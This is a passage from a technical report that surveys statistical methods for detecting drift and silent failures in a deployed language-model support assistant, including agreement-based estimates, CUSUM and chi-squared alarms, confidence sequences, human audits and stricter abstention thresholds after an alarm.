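A weaker assumption is that agreement and accuracy respond to a shift in the same way, even if they are not equal. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on old data against their accuracy on new data, the points often fall on a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that for neural networks, the agreement rates of pairs of models then fall on nearly the same line. An operator can draw the agreement line without labels and use it to estimate accuracy:

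1. Run several models on the old and new questions, and measure how often each pair agrees on each set.
2. Fit Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and makes the points easier to fit with a line.
3. Put a model's accuracy on the old questions into the same formula to estimate its accuracy on the new ones.

Suppose pairs of models that agreed on 90% of the old questions agree on 80% of the new ones, and pairs that agreed on 80% now agree on 66%. If the support assistant was right on 82% of the old questions, the line through these points gives an estimated accuracy of about 69% on the new ones. If the agreement points do not form a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the operator should discard the estimate.

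*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the method on language models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, after fine-tuning them for each task. For questions about Reddit comments, the estimated scores were off by 3.6% on average, compared with 19.1% for average thresholded confidence (the entropy-based estimate described earlier) and 26.6% for agreement used directly as the estimate. On new Wikipedia articles, thresholded confidence was slightly better, with an error of 5.2% compared with 6.3%.

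The quality of the estimates also depends on how the copies differ. Fine-tuned copies of a single model gave good estimates if their final layers started from different random values. Copies that saw the same examples in a different order agreed too often on new data, and the estimation error for Reddit comments rose from 3.5% to 9.6%.

The method was unreliable for pre-trained models used without fine-tuning, as language models often are. The tested models are also several generations old.

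### Training models to disagree

A monitor can train copies to disagree rather than wait for them to do so. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) train a new classifier to match the labels on the old data and contradict the deployed classifier on new, unlabelled inputs. The new classifier can hardly do both if the new inputs resemble the old ones. If they are different enough, the old data places few limits on its answers, so it can disagree freely.

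Training gives each new input a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of new inputs, so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one old example right. The procedure trains up to five classifiers in sequence, each to disagree on the new inputs where the earlier ones did not. The monitor repeats this procedure 100 times on held-out old data and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new inputs exceeds the disagreement in 95% of those runs.

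With only ten tissue images from a different hospital, the test detected the shift in 97% of trials, compared with 10% for disagreement among ordinary copies. It detected a subtler shift, from CIFAR-10 to a newer collection of similar photographs, in 37% of trials with ten images and 83% with fifty. High disagreement shows that the old data does not determine the correct answers for the new inputs, but the deployed classifier may still be getting them right.

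Training a new set of classifiers for every batch takes a lot of compute. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces this training with sampling. The last layer of its classifier produces a distribution over scores, from which the monitor draws many alternative sets of predictions. The monitor records the highest disagreement between any of these sets and the classifier's average prediction, then compares it with the same figure for normal batches. It doesn't need to keep the training data. The tests used medical records and images. Both detectors assume a fixed list of possible answers, so a support assistant that writes free text would first need a classifier on top.

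### Two answers from a reasoning model

More recent methods use language models directly. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, sample two answers to each unlabelled question and record whether they agree. Across many questions with similar confidence scores, the share of agreeing pairs estimates how often the model repeats an answer at that score, though a single pair is weak evidence about its own question. The method fits an increasing step function from score to agreement rate and uses its output as the new confidence. After this calibration, the model gives only one answer per question.

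The score can be the average token probability or the output of a probe trained to predict agreement from the model's hidden states. Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on five mathematics and question-answering datasets, using 400 unlabelled questions from each dataset for calibration. The last three columns show tests with calibration questions from other languages or datasets.

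| Confidence score | AUROC, no shift | ECE, no shift | ECE, new languages | ECE, new mathematics set | ECE, new question-answering set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.655 | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, recalibrated on agreement | 0.647 | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Probe trained on agreement | 0.685 | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 new samples | 0.836 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

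The probe transferred better than recalibrated token probabilities, which did worse than the raw ones on a new mathematics set. But the probe's calibration error on mathematics was still about double the 0.046 measured without a shift. AUROC will matter more to an operator who uses an answering threshold, and the probe improved it only a little, while using 100 samples improved it a lot.

The company can use the same pairs to detect drift by tracking the share that agree each week. Each pair gives only a yes or a no, so this measure is noisy. If 80% of pairs normally agree, the share in a sample of 256 questions will vary by about five points in either direction by chance.

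This method assigns high confidence to a model that repeats its mistakes, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows how common such mistakes can be. Fifty-three students each sampled 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 models on graduate-level science and competition mathematics, totaling 265,000 answers. The correlation between self-agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in every test but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

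Zollo and colleagues tested reasoning models on mostly easier questions, while the other study tested GPT-4.1 without instructing it to reason. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. Agreement is probably more informative when a model reaches its answer by a different route each time, but a 28% error rate is still far too high for a company with a 5% target.

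### Distractors and neighbouring facts

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows only how much its answer varies through random sampling. Paraphrase sampling also varies the wording, and two newer methods add misleading information or ask about related facts.

In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) try to change a model's answers on classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. For every label that the model did not choose, they add a distractor to the prompt. The distractor can be a claim that Wikipedia gives the other label, a question about whether the other label could be right, or a misleading sentence inserted into the text being classified. With c labels and m distractors for each rejected one, this takes (c − 1) × m extra calls per question. A support assistant that sorts messages into five categories would need eight extra calls per message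 with two distractors per rejected category.

The method then calculates two kinds of instability:

μ = (1/k) × Σ (confidence in the new answer, counted only if the answer changed)

δ = |original confidence − average confidence under distraction|

where k is the number of distractors. Suppose the model starts with a confidence of 0.90. Under four distractors, it switches once with a confidence of 0.80 and keeps its answer three times with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85. Then μ is 0.80/4 = 0.20 and δ is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The ratio (1 − μ)/δ, rescaled using a small labelled set, determines how far to reduce the original confidence.

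The adjustment lowered the average expected calibration error from 23% to 7% across seven benchmarks and six models. It can only reduce confidence, so it suits overconfident models. Accuracy also fell steeply as μ rose, which is more useful for monitoring. For answers with a μ of 0.2 or less, accuracy was often above 80% to 90%. A company could therefore track average μ on a sample of messages, although a model that keeps giving the same wrong answers would still look stable.

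Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Illusions of Confidence?* that perfect self-agreement can be fragile. They selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents backing a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

They then tested whether knowledge of related facts predicts which answers will survive. Their dataset has 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbouring questions, for example about other parts of the same person's career. The score for a fact is

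S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. The table shows how much accuracy fell under pressure from other agents, for facts that the model had always answered correctly beforehand.

| Model | Highest-scoring 35% | Lowest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
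| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

Neighbouring facts carry information that repeated sampling misses. But computing the score requires the right answers to all the neighbouring questions and over 100 samples per fact, so it suits an occasional audit of important facts better than weekly monitoring. Xu and colleagues also left out facts that change over time, and an outdated belief can be perfectly consistent with its neighbours. For example, an assistant that learned the 30-day refund window will also say that a customer can return a router on day 20 but not on day 35.

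### Errors that models share

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and different models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models that picked wrong options at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

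Common ancestry explains only some of this overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. In a smaller, exploratory test, Ding found that GPT and Claude models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance, at least for the two smaller sizes.

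Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured what this overlap does to monitoring. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims were true. If the models in a pair accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

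The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Both would accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, but 9.8% if the correlation were 0.36. At that correlation, disagreement would expose only about half of each model's errors. In the real tests, which mostly used probes on the models' hidden states, disagreement exposed about 40% of the better probe's errors.

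Some shared errors can be detected without labels. A company could ask two models to judge both "the refund window is longer than 20 days" and "the refund window is 20 days or less". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers, 8% to 37% were false across three datasets, but contradictions of this kind proved only 2% to 11% of the accepted claims false. In many of the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct judgement. For example, two models with the same outdated refund policy would both do this.

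### Choosing the second model

Gorbett and colleagues found that using a second model from a different developer did little to prevent both models from accepting the same false claims. For one type of probe, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models from other families were somewhat less accurate on average, which hid part of the benefit. When the comparison was limited to families with several models, the accuracy gap disappeared, but the gain was still only one percentage point for the first type of probe and zero for the second.

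The formula shows why the second model's accuracy can matter more than its family. In the example with two 20% error rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the overlap from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the original correlation but using a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. The gain would be smaller if the better model's errors were more correlated with the first model's, which the results on accurate models suggest is possible.

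The overlap for individual pairs varied far more than these averages, from 0.5% to 29%. A company should therefore measure the overlap for its own two models on questions it has already labelled, and measure it again when the questions change, because two models that make different mistakes about routers may make the same mistakes about contracts.

Whether disagreement reveals outdated facts depends mostly on what information the second model has. If neither model has seen the new refund policy, their disagreement rate cannot reflect the change, for the same reason that entropy cannot. A second model with a later training cutoff may know about widely reported changes, but it needs the company's current documents in its prompt to know the company's own policies. It can then answer "14 days" when the assistant says "30 days", and reviewers can use the disagreement to find the reply they need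 to check.

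## Turning a signal into an alarm

Entropy, disagreement and coverage all vary from week to week even when nothing has changed. To turn one of them into an alarm, a company has to decide how large a change is too large to be chance. It must choose the reference data that define normal behaviour, the number of recent questions to compare with them (the window length), the statistic that measures the difference, and an acceptable rate of false alarms.

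These choices affect each other. A longer window can reveal smaller changes, but it takes longer to fill with questions from after the shift. A lower rate of false alarms requires a higher limit on the statistic, which also delays real alarms.

### Building the reference

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives an example of a reasonable-looking reference that makes an alarm useless. The paper simulates a monitor for AI agents in a bank. The monitor represents each piece of an agent's written reasoning as 128 numbers, then measures the distance between the average of 500 approved examples and the average of the latest 100. A developer might estimate what distance is normal by repeatedly splitting the 500 approved examples in half and comparing the halves. If the limit is the distance that only 5% of these splits exceed, the alarm should go off in 5% of normal checks, but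 in the simulation it went off in about 90%.

The cause is a difference in sample sizes. Without drift, this distance is on average proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. This sum is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the live check, so the typical live distance is 50% larger. With 128 numbers, much of the random variation averages out, so the 5% limit is only about 20% above the typical distance between halves. Nearly every live check therefore exceeds the limit.

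Narayanan and Nagaraj solve the sample-size problem by drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the approved examples, with replacement, and setting the limit from the distances between them. With this limit, all seven agents with drift triggered an alarm and none of the ten normal agents did. The data were artificial and the drift was large, so this is weak evidence about detecting real drift, but the sample-size problem can affect any monitor.

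Random draws can also understate how much real traffic varies, because similar questions arrive together during an outage or after a bill goes out. A company with enough history can instead calculate the statistic on many past windows of the same length.

### Comparing scores and predicted answers

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, described earlier for entropy, works for any confidence score. With n reference scores and m recent ones, a false-alarm rate of 5% corresponds to a limit of about

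1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 2,048 reference scores, the limit is 0.09 for a window of 256, as in the earlier entropy example, but 0.19 for 50 and 0.05 for 1,000. A window of 50 could therefore easily miss that example's gap of 0.15.

A chi-squared test compares how often the model gives each answer. For each category, it takes the observed count O and the count E expected from the reference, and adds up

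χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose the support assistant sorts messages into four categories, and an outage begins. The table shows invented counts for a window of 50 messages.

| Category | Expected | Observed | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 20 | 12 | 3.2 |
| Faults | 15 | 27 | 9.6 |
| Contracts | 10 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Refunds | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |

The total is 13.9, above the 5% limit of 7.8 for four categories. The test needs no labels because it counts the model's own answers. It suits label shift, where each message can look normal and get a normal confidence score. If the assistant writes free text, the company first has to sort the replies into categories.

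### CUSUM

Both of these tests look at one window at a time, so a small change that lasts for weeks may never exceed the limit. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses as they arrive. It first converts each new uncertainty score into z, the number of standard deviations above the reference average. The update rule is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

where k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S reaches a limit h.

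Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 5. In normal traffic z averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling S back towards zero. If a shift raises the average z to 1, the average excess is 0.5 per question and S reaches 5 in about ten questions, as in this run:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
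| z − 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

A limit of 5 is too low for a busy service. If normal scores are independent and follow a bell curve, it gives a false alarm about every 900 questions, or roughly once a day for a company that receives 1,000 questions a day. Raising the limit to 10 increases the gap between false alarms to about 140,000 questions, while the average delay after this shift only doubles to about 20 questions. Real scores rarely fit those assumptions, so the company should test the limit on past traffic.

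### Six detectors on the same streams

*SHIFT-JEV* compared detectors using two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, that choose from a list of options. Each simulated stream had 200 normal items followed by 200 more, of which 25%, 50% or 100% came from a shifted source. There were 50 streams for each source and percentage. The table shows how many streams triggered an alarm when all of the last 200 items were shifted, with the smaller model's result first. The last column gives false alarms on separate streams without a shift.

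| Detector | New subject area | New kinds of request | Different class mix | Altered option list | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on highest probability | 98% / 97% | 98% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 34% / 8% | 2% / 5% |
| CUSUM on entropy | 33% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 9% / 5% | 4% / 4% |
| CUSUM on distance from reference inputs | 97% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 6% / 5% |
| CUSUM on a learned risk score | 99% / 97% | 100% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 36% / 20% | 7% / 3% |
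| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the risk score | 97% / 99% | 100% / 96% | 0% / 0% | 31% / 33% | 3% / 7% |
| Chi-squared on predicted answers | 97% / 94% | 94% / 98% | 95% / 99% | 70% / 64% | 6% / 10% |

Only the chi-squared test detected the change in class mix, after about 36 items. When half of the later items were shifted, it still detected 80% and 86% of these changes. Its results on new subject areas look better than they are because new tasks bring new categories, and the test puts any category missing from the reference into an "unseen" group.

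Entropy did surprisingly badly given how well the highest probability worked, possibly because *SHIFT-JEV* normalises entropy for the number of options. Some of the new tasks had many more options than the normal ones, up to 77. Having more options lowers the highest probability but doesn't necessarily raise normalised entropy.

Several detectors exceeded the 5% target for false alarms. *SHIFT-JEV* recommends running CUSUM on distance together with the chi-squared test. The pair covers most of these shifts, but the company gets the false alarms of both. For the larger model, between 10% and 15% of normal streams would trigger at least one of them.

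### An unexpected fall in coverage

Coverage is the easiest signal to monitor because the system already records which questions it passes to staff. If the assistant normally answers 70% of questions, it has about a 4% chance of answering fewer than 65% of a random sample of 256.

But monitoring coverage at a single threshold can miss a change. In the earlier entropy example, the share of questions answered stayed at 70%, but with a looser entropy limit of 0.7 it would have fallen from 90% to 75%. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore monitor ten thresholds at once in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They calculate a lower bound on normal coverage at each threshold and average the amounts by which a new window's coverage falls below its bound.

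The experiments used image classifiers rather than language models. For one classifier and windows of 50 images, the coverage method separated shifted windows from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. With windows of 1,000 images, both methods were almost perfect. The coverage method is also far faster, because it stores only ten thresholds and bounds instead of the whole reference set.

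The significance test assumes no shortfall without drift. But the bounds describe long-run coverage, and a normal window of 50 will often fall slightly below them by chance. The AUROC does not depend on this assumption, but the false-alarm rate does, so a company should set its alarm threshold using normal windows. The method responds only to falls in coverage, so it will miss a shift that makes the model more confident.

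### Why repeated checks need correction

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to one check. If a company runs twenty independent checks on unchanged traffic, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With weekly checks, it reaches 93% after a year.

The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction described earlier, which allows each of the twenty checks a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. This works only if the company knows in advance how many checks it will run. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a version for an unlimited number of checks, in which check i gets a share of 6/(π²i²) of the total false-alarm rate. With a total of 5%, the first check gets 3% and the twentieth less than 0.01%, so drift that begins late triggers an alarm only if the evidence for it is very strong.

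### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

The betting method described earlier avoids this problem. If nothing has changed and the bets are fair, the chance that the gambler's money *ever* reaches 20 times the starting sum is at most 1 in 20. A company can therefore check after every question and raise an alarm if the money reaches that level, and its total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% however long the monitor runs.

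A confidence sequence does the same for an error rate. An ordinary 95% lower bound has a 95% chance of being correct at one moment chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new bound after every observation, with a 95% chance that all of them are correct. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran a simulation with a 10% limit on the chance that any bound was wrong. Under continuous checking, ordinary bounds soon exceeded that limit, while a confidence sequence stayed within it.

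An always-valid monitor raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem. Glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a guide to a software library, simulates 50 weekly batches of 100 conversations, with people checking 20 from each batch. The alarm threshold is a hallucination rate of 30%. When the true rate stayed at 28%, separate weekly intervals gave four false alarms and the always-valid monitor gave none. The monitor used a confidence level of only 70%, so it had up to a 30% chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

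In a second simulation, the rate began to rise after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The monitor raised its alarm in week 38, when the true weekly rate was about 55%. The delay was long partly because the monitor tracks the average since the start, so the good early weeks offset the bad later ones.

Podkopaev and Ramdas reduce this problem by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee is then a minimum average time before a false alarm, instead of a limit on the chance of ever raising one. If each test has a false-alarm probability of 1% and the company starts one a week, that average is at least 100 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another change detector, whose expected delay is shorter for larger rises in error.

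### Alarms within a single answer

Repeated checking also matters when a monitor follows one long answer as the model writes it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a monitor that uses a second model (a verifier) to score each step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold.

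The method sets this threshold on whole answers to account for the repeated checks within each one. A correct answer counts as a false alarm if its score falls below the threshold at any step. With 199 correct answers and a 5% false-alarm target, for example, the basic version of the method may flag at most nine of them.

On mathematics problems, the threshold stopped wrong solutions after about half of their steps, earlier than two sequential tests that are more complex. No method consistently caught the most wrong or harmful answers. A sequential test caught the most in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, while the threshold caught the most on another set of harmful outputs. One of the sequential tests exceeded its false-alarm target on some mathematics problems.

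The choice of score mattered more than the choice of test. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, monitors using the verifier caught over 90% of Mistral 7B's wrong solutions, but those using the model's own token probabilities caught about half. These results concern errors in single answers, so they do not show that a simple threshold would also rival sequential tests at detecting drift in traffic.

### Harmful and harmless drift

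Many shifts do not make a model less accurate. In *SHIFT-JEV*, after fine-tuning, the smaller model was right on 89% to 90% of items with the altered class mix, compared with 79% of normal items, because the altered items came from an easier task. The chi-squared alarm correctly detected the change in mix, but retraining the model in response might have wasted money.

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore define harmful drift as a rise in the error rate beyond a chosen tolerance, ε. Their monitor raises an alarm when

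lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the reference error rate + ε

Suppose the assistant's reference error rate is 5%, with an upper bound of 6%, and the company tolerates a rise of two percentage points. The alarm then goes off when the lower bound on the current rate exceeds 8%.

In one test, a network that reads handwritten digits received images with several kinds of distortion. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, although to a person it looks like the mildest.

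This approach needs labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number by combining a few human labels with many from another model:

estimated error = judge's rate on unlabelled answers + (human rate − judge's rate on labelled answers)

If the judge marks 12% of unlabelled answers as wrong, but finds only six errors in 100 checked answers where people find nine, it undercounts by 3 percentage points, and the estimated error rate is 12% + 3% = 15%. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee does not depend on the judge's quality.

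Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model that answered benchmark questions. At each step, the monitor received one human label and 15 unlabelled answers, and harder questions began at step 200. The average error rate since the start passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with 530 for human labels alone. Even with GPT-4.1, the method saved only about 80 human labels and needed thousands of judge calls, so it makes most sense where human review is expensive.

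An earlier approach predicted harm from unlabelled traffic. In *Towards Need-Based Spoken Language Understanding Model Updates*, Do, Gaspers and colleagues (2022) describe a drift detector for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Alexa used a separate language-understanding model for each subject, such as music. They trained a classifier on past releases to predict whether a model's error rate had risen, and the change in average confidence was its most useful input. For one type of model, 76% of the models the classifier would have left in place had not got worse, compared with 45% when the models were chosen at random.

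In a ten-day live test, Amazon retrained only the models that the detector flagged, about half of them. This cut GPU training costs by 46.4%, with no significant rise in errors compared with retraining every model. The test did not include a comparison with retraining no models or a random half, so it is unclear how much the detector contributed.

### Small labelled audits

A company can detect silent failures and changed facts by having staff check a random sample of the answers that customers received. If they check 100 answers and find five wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of

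√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 2.2 percentage points

The exact 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so an audit of this size cannot confirm that the assistant meets a 5% target. It can still reveal a large failure if, for example, the company raises an alarm when at least ten of the 100 answers are wrong.

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 18% | 99% |

The last row is the silent failure from the start of the report, which the scores did not reveal. One audit of 100 answers would almost certainly find it.

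Weekly audits are repeated checks too, so with this rule the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 77%. The company could use a confidence sequence instead, or treat the alarm as a reason to check several hundred more answers before changing anything. Checking 400 answers halves the standard error to 1.1 points.

### Fixed test questions

An audit can show that errors have increased without showing why. The fixed test questions described earlier help with this, because they separate a changed model from changed traffic. Combining them with the audit and the scores on customers' questions narrows down the cause:

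| Scores on fixed questions | Scores on customers' questions | Errors in the audit | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Any | The model, its settings or its documents changed |
| Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged | Harmless change in traffic |
| Unchanged | Changed | Higher | Harmful change in traffic |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher | A changed fact, or new questions that the model gets wrong confidently |

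Using the same questions each time also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the assistant gets 164 of 200 fixed questions right one month and 148 the next. If the two months had used separate random samples of questions, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. But with fixed questions, the company can compare the answers question by question. If 24 went from right to wrong and only eight from wrong to right, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

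When a provider updates an agent's underlying model, Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend suspending the agent until the company builds a new reference and recalculates the alarm limit. For a support assistant, the company could pass all questions to staff in the meantime, or keep the old model running if the provider still offers it.

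## Changing the threshold after an alarm

Passing every question to staff after an alarm is safe but expensive, so a company will usually want its model to keep answering some questions during the investigation. The company can change the answering threshold in several ways, which need different amounts of new labelled data.

| Response | New labels after the alarm | What has to hold | Main cost |
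|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a stricter threshold prepared in advance | None | Wrong answers mostly score lower than right ones | Lower coverage |
| Use the threshold of the group that a question resembles | None | New questions belong to a group with its own calibration set | Labels for every group in advance |
| Reweight the old calibration data | None, only recent unlabelled questions | Only the mix of questions or answers has changed | A less precise threshold |
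| Adjust the threshold after every answer | A steady supply | Feedback is quick and complete | Constant checking |
| Certify a new threshold | Often hundreds | Traffic has settled into its new pattern | Labelling and delay |

### A stricter threshold prepared in advance

*SHIFT-JEV* tested stricter thresholds with the two Qwen models from the earlier comparison of detectors, which choose from a list of options. The calibration questions came from four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news articles, and two practice shifts, science exam questions and labelling emotions. The nine test environments were:

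- bank customers' requests, with 77 possible categories
- financial tweets, with 20 categories
- MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark
- two sets of news articles with an altered mix of topics
- requests to an assistant, half of which fitted none of the named options
- ordinary questions with the options reordered, reworded or extended by a near-duplicate (three sets).

Three training runs per model gave 27 tests for each abstention rule. A violation is a test in which selective risk exceeded the target.

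Fine-tuning and fitting the temperature had already lowered the average ECE in these environments from 0.289 to 0.087 for the smaller model and from 0.182 to 0.078 for the larger one. But better calibration did not guarantee a safe threshold. The rules in the next table all use the same calibrated models, yet their results differ widely.

The simplest score is the highest option probability. The learned uncertainty score is a logistic regression that predicts errors from this probability, the gap between the two most likely options, the entropy and the number of options. The full score also uses the total probability on valid option labels and, for the smaller model, whether reordering the options changes the answer. All the thresholds except the conformal one come from Learn-then-Test at 90% confidence. The table gives results for a 10% target, with the smaller model first.

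| Score and threshold | Coverage | Average risk | Violations in 27 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, all calibration data | 43.4% / 55.5% | 16.0% / 7.7% | 15 / 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score, all calibration data | 37.9% / 55.8% | 6.4% / 4.8% | 5 / 3 |
| Full score, all calibration data | 39.1% / 55.9% | 7.5% / 4.7% | 8 / 3 |
| Full score, ordinary tasks only | 33.3% / 60.4% | 5.5% / 6.2% | 4 / 6 |
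| Full score, routing by distance | 33.3% / 60.1% | 5.2% / 6.2% | 4 / 6 |
| Full score, stricter threshold for every question | 32.8% / 52.7% | 5.8% / 3.8% | 3 / 2 |
| Score that includes drift distance | 27.5% / 63.5% | 5.0% / 7.7% | 4 / 9 |
| Conformal set, answer if it has one member | 53.6% / 73.8% | 24.5% / 12.1% | 14 / 9 |

Replacing the highest probability with the learned score cut violations from 15 to 5 on the smaller model. Both scores separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well (AUROC about 0.75), so better ranking does not explain the drop. *SHIFT-JEV* suggests that a single threshold on the highest probability does not transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options. A probability of 0.7 means something different with two options than with 77, and the learned score can account for that difference.

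Two thresholds were certified separately, one on the ordinary tasks and one on the practice shifts, and the stricter threshold in the table is the lower-risk of the two. Applying it to every question produced fewer violations than any other threshold rule. Compared with routing, it reduced the larger model's coverage by 7.4 percentage points in the shifted environments and by 7.6 points on ordinary questions. It barely reduced the smaller model's coverage at a 10% target but reduced it by 10.4 points at a 20% target.

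This result is post hoc because *SHIFT-JEV* found the rule by recalculating thresholds after the main experiment. A variant of the routed score that omits the signal for valid labels had only one violation on the smaller model. Even without a shift, a guarantee at 90% confidence would allow an average of 2.7 violations in 27 tests, so differences of one or two violations mean little.

The average risks also make all the rules look better than they are, because an environment with no answers counts as zero risk. On the bank requests and financial tweets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident in, so no useful threshold could have met a 10% target there.

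At a 5% target, the routed system had no violations because it answered almost no questions, so the violation count is only informative alongside coverage. Coverage in the shifted environments was 0% for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger one, and in five of the six runs the system also declined every ordinary question. With 60 to 350 answered calibration questions, the upper bound falls below 5% only if fewer than about 2% to 3% of the answers are wrong. In one run, the procedure ended because the strictest threshold failed, although later thresholds would have passed.

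*SHIFT-JEV* also simulated streams in which the system switched to the stricter threshold after an alarm. The table compares this system with one that used the learned uncertainty score and never switched.

| Model and shift | Coverage, fixed / switching | Risk, fixed / switching | Streams above 10% risk, fixed / switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, general knowledge | 18.2% / 9.2% | 27.3% / 9.9% | 98% / 44% |
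| Larger, general knowledge | 66.5% / 59.3% | 16.0% / 12.5% | 100% / 84% |
| Larger, strongly altered news mix | 93.5% / 86.3% | 8.6% / 5.5% | 20% / 0% |
| Smaller, assistant requests | 14.0% / 4.6% | 7.2% / 8.6% | 20% / 38% |

The two systems already used different scores and thresholds before the alarm, so switching may explain only part of the difference. The last row looks worse than it is because, at 4.6% coverage, the system answered only about nine of the 200 questions after the change, and a single error among nine answers puts the error rate above 10%. Still, the remaining answers were no safer than before.

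### Routing questions to a group's threshold

A system can apply a stricter threshold only to unfamiliar questions instead of to every question. *SHIFT-JEV* measures how far a question's hidden state lies from the nearest reference questions in each known group. If the closest group is near enough, the question gets that group's threshold. Otherwise it gets the stricter threshold described above.

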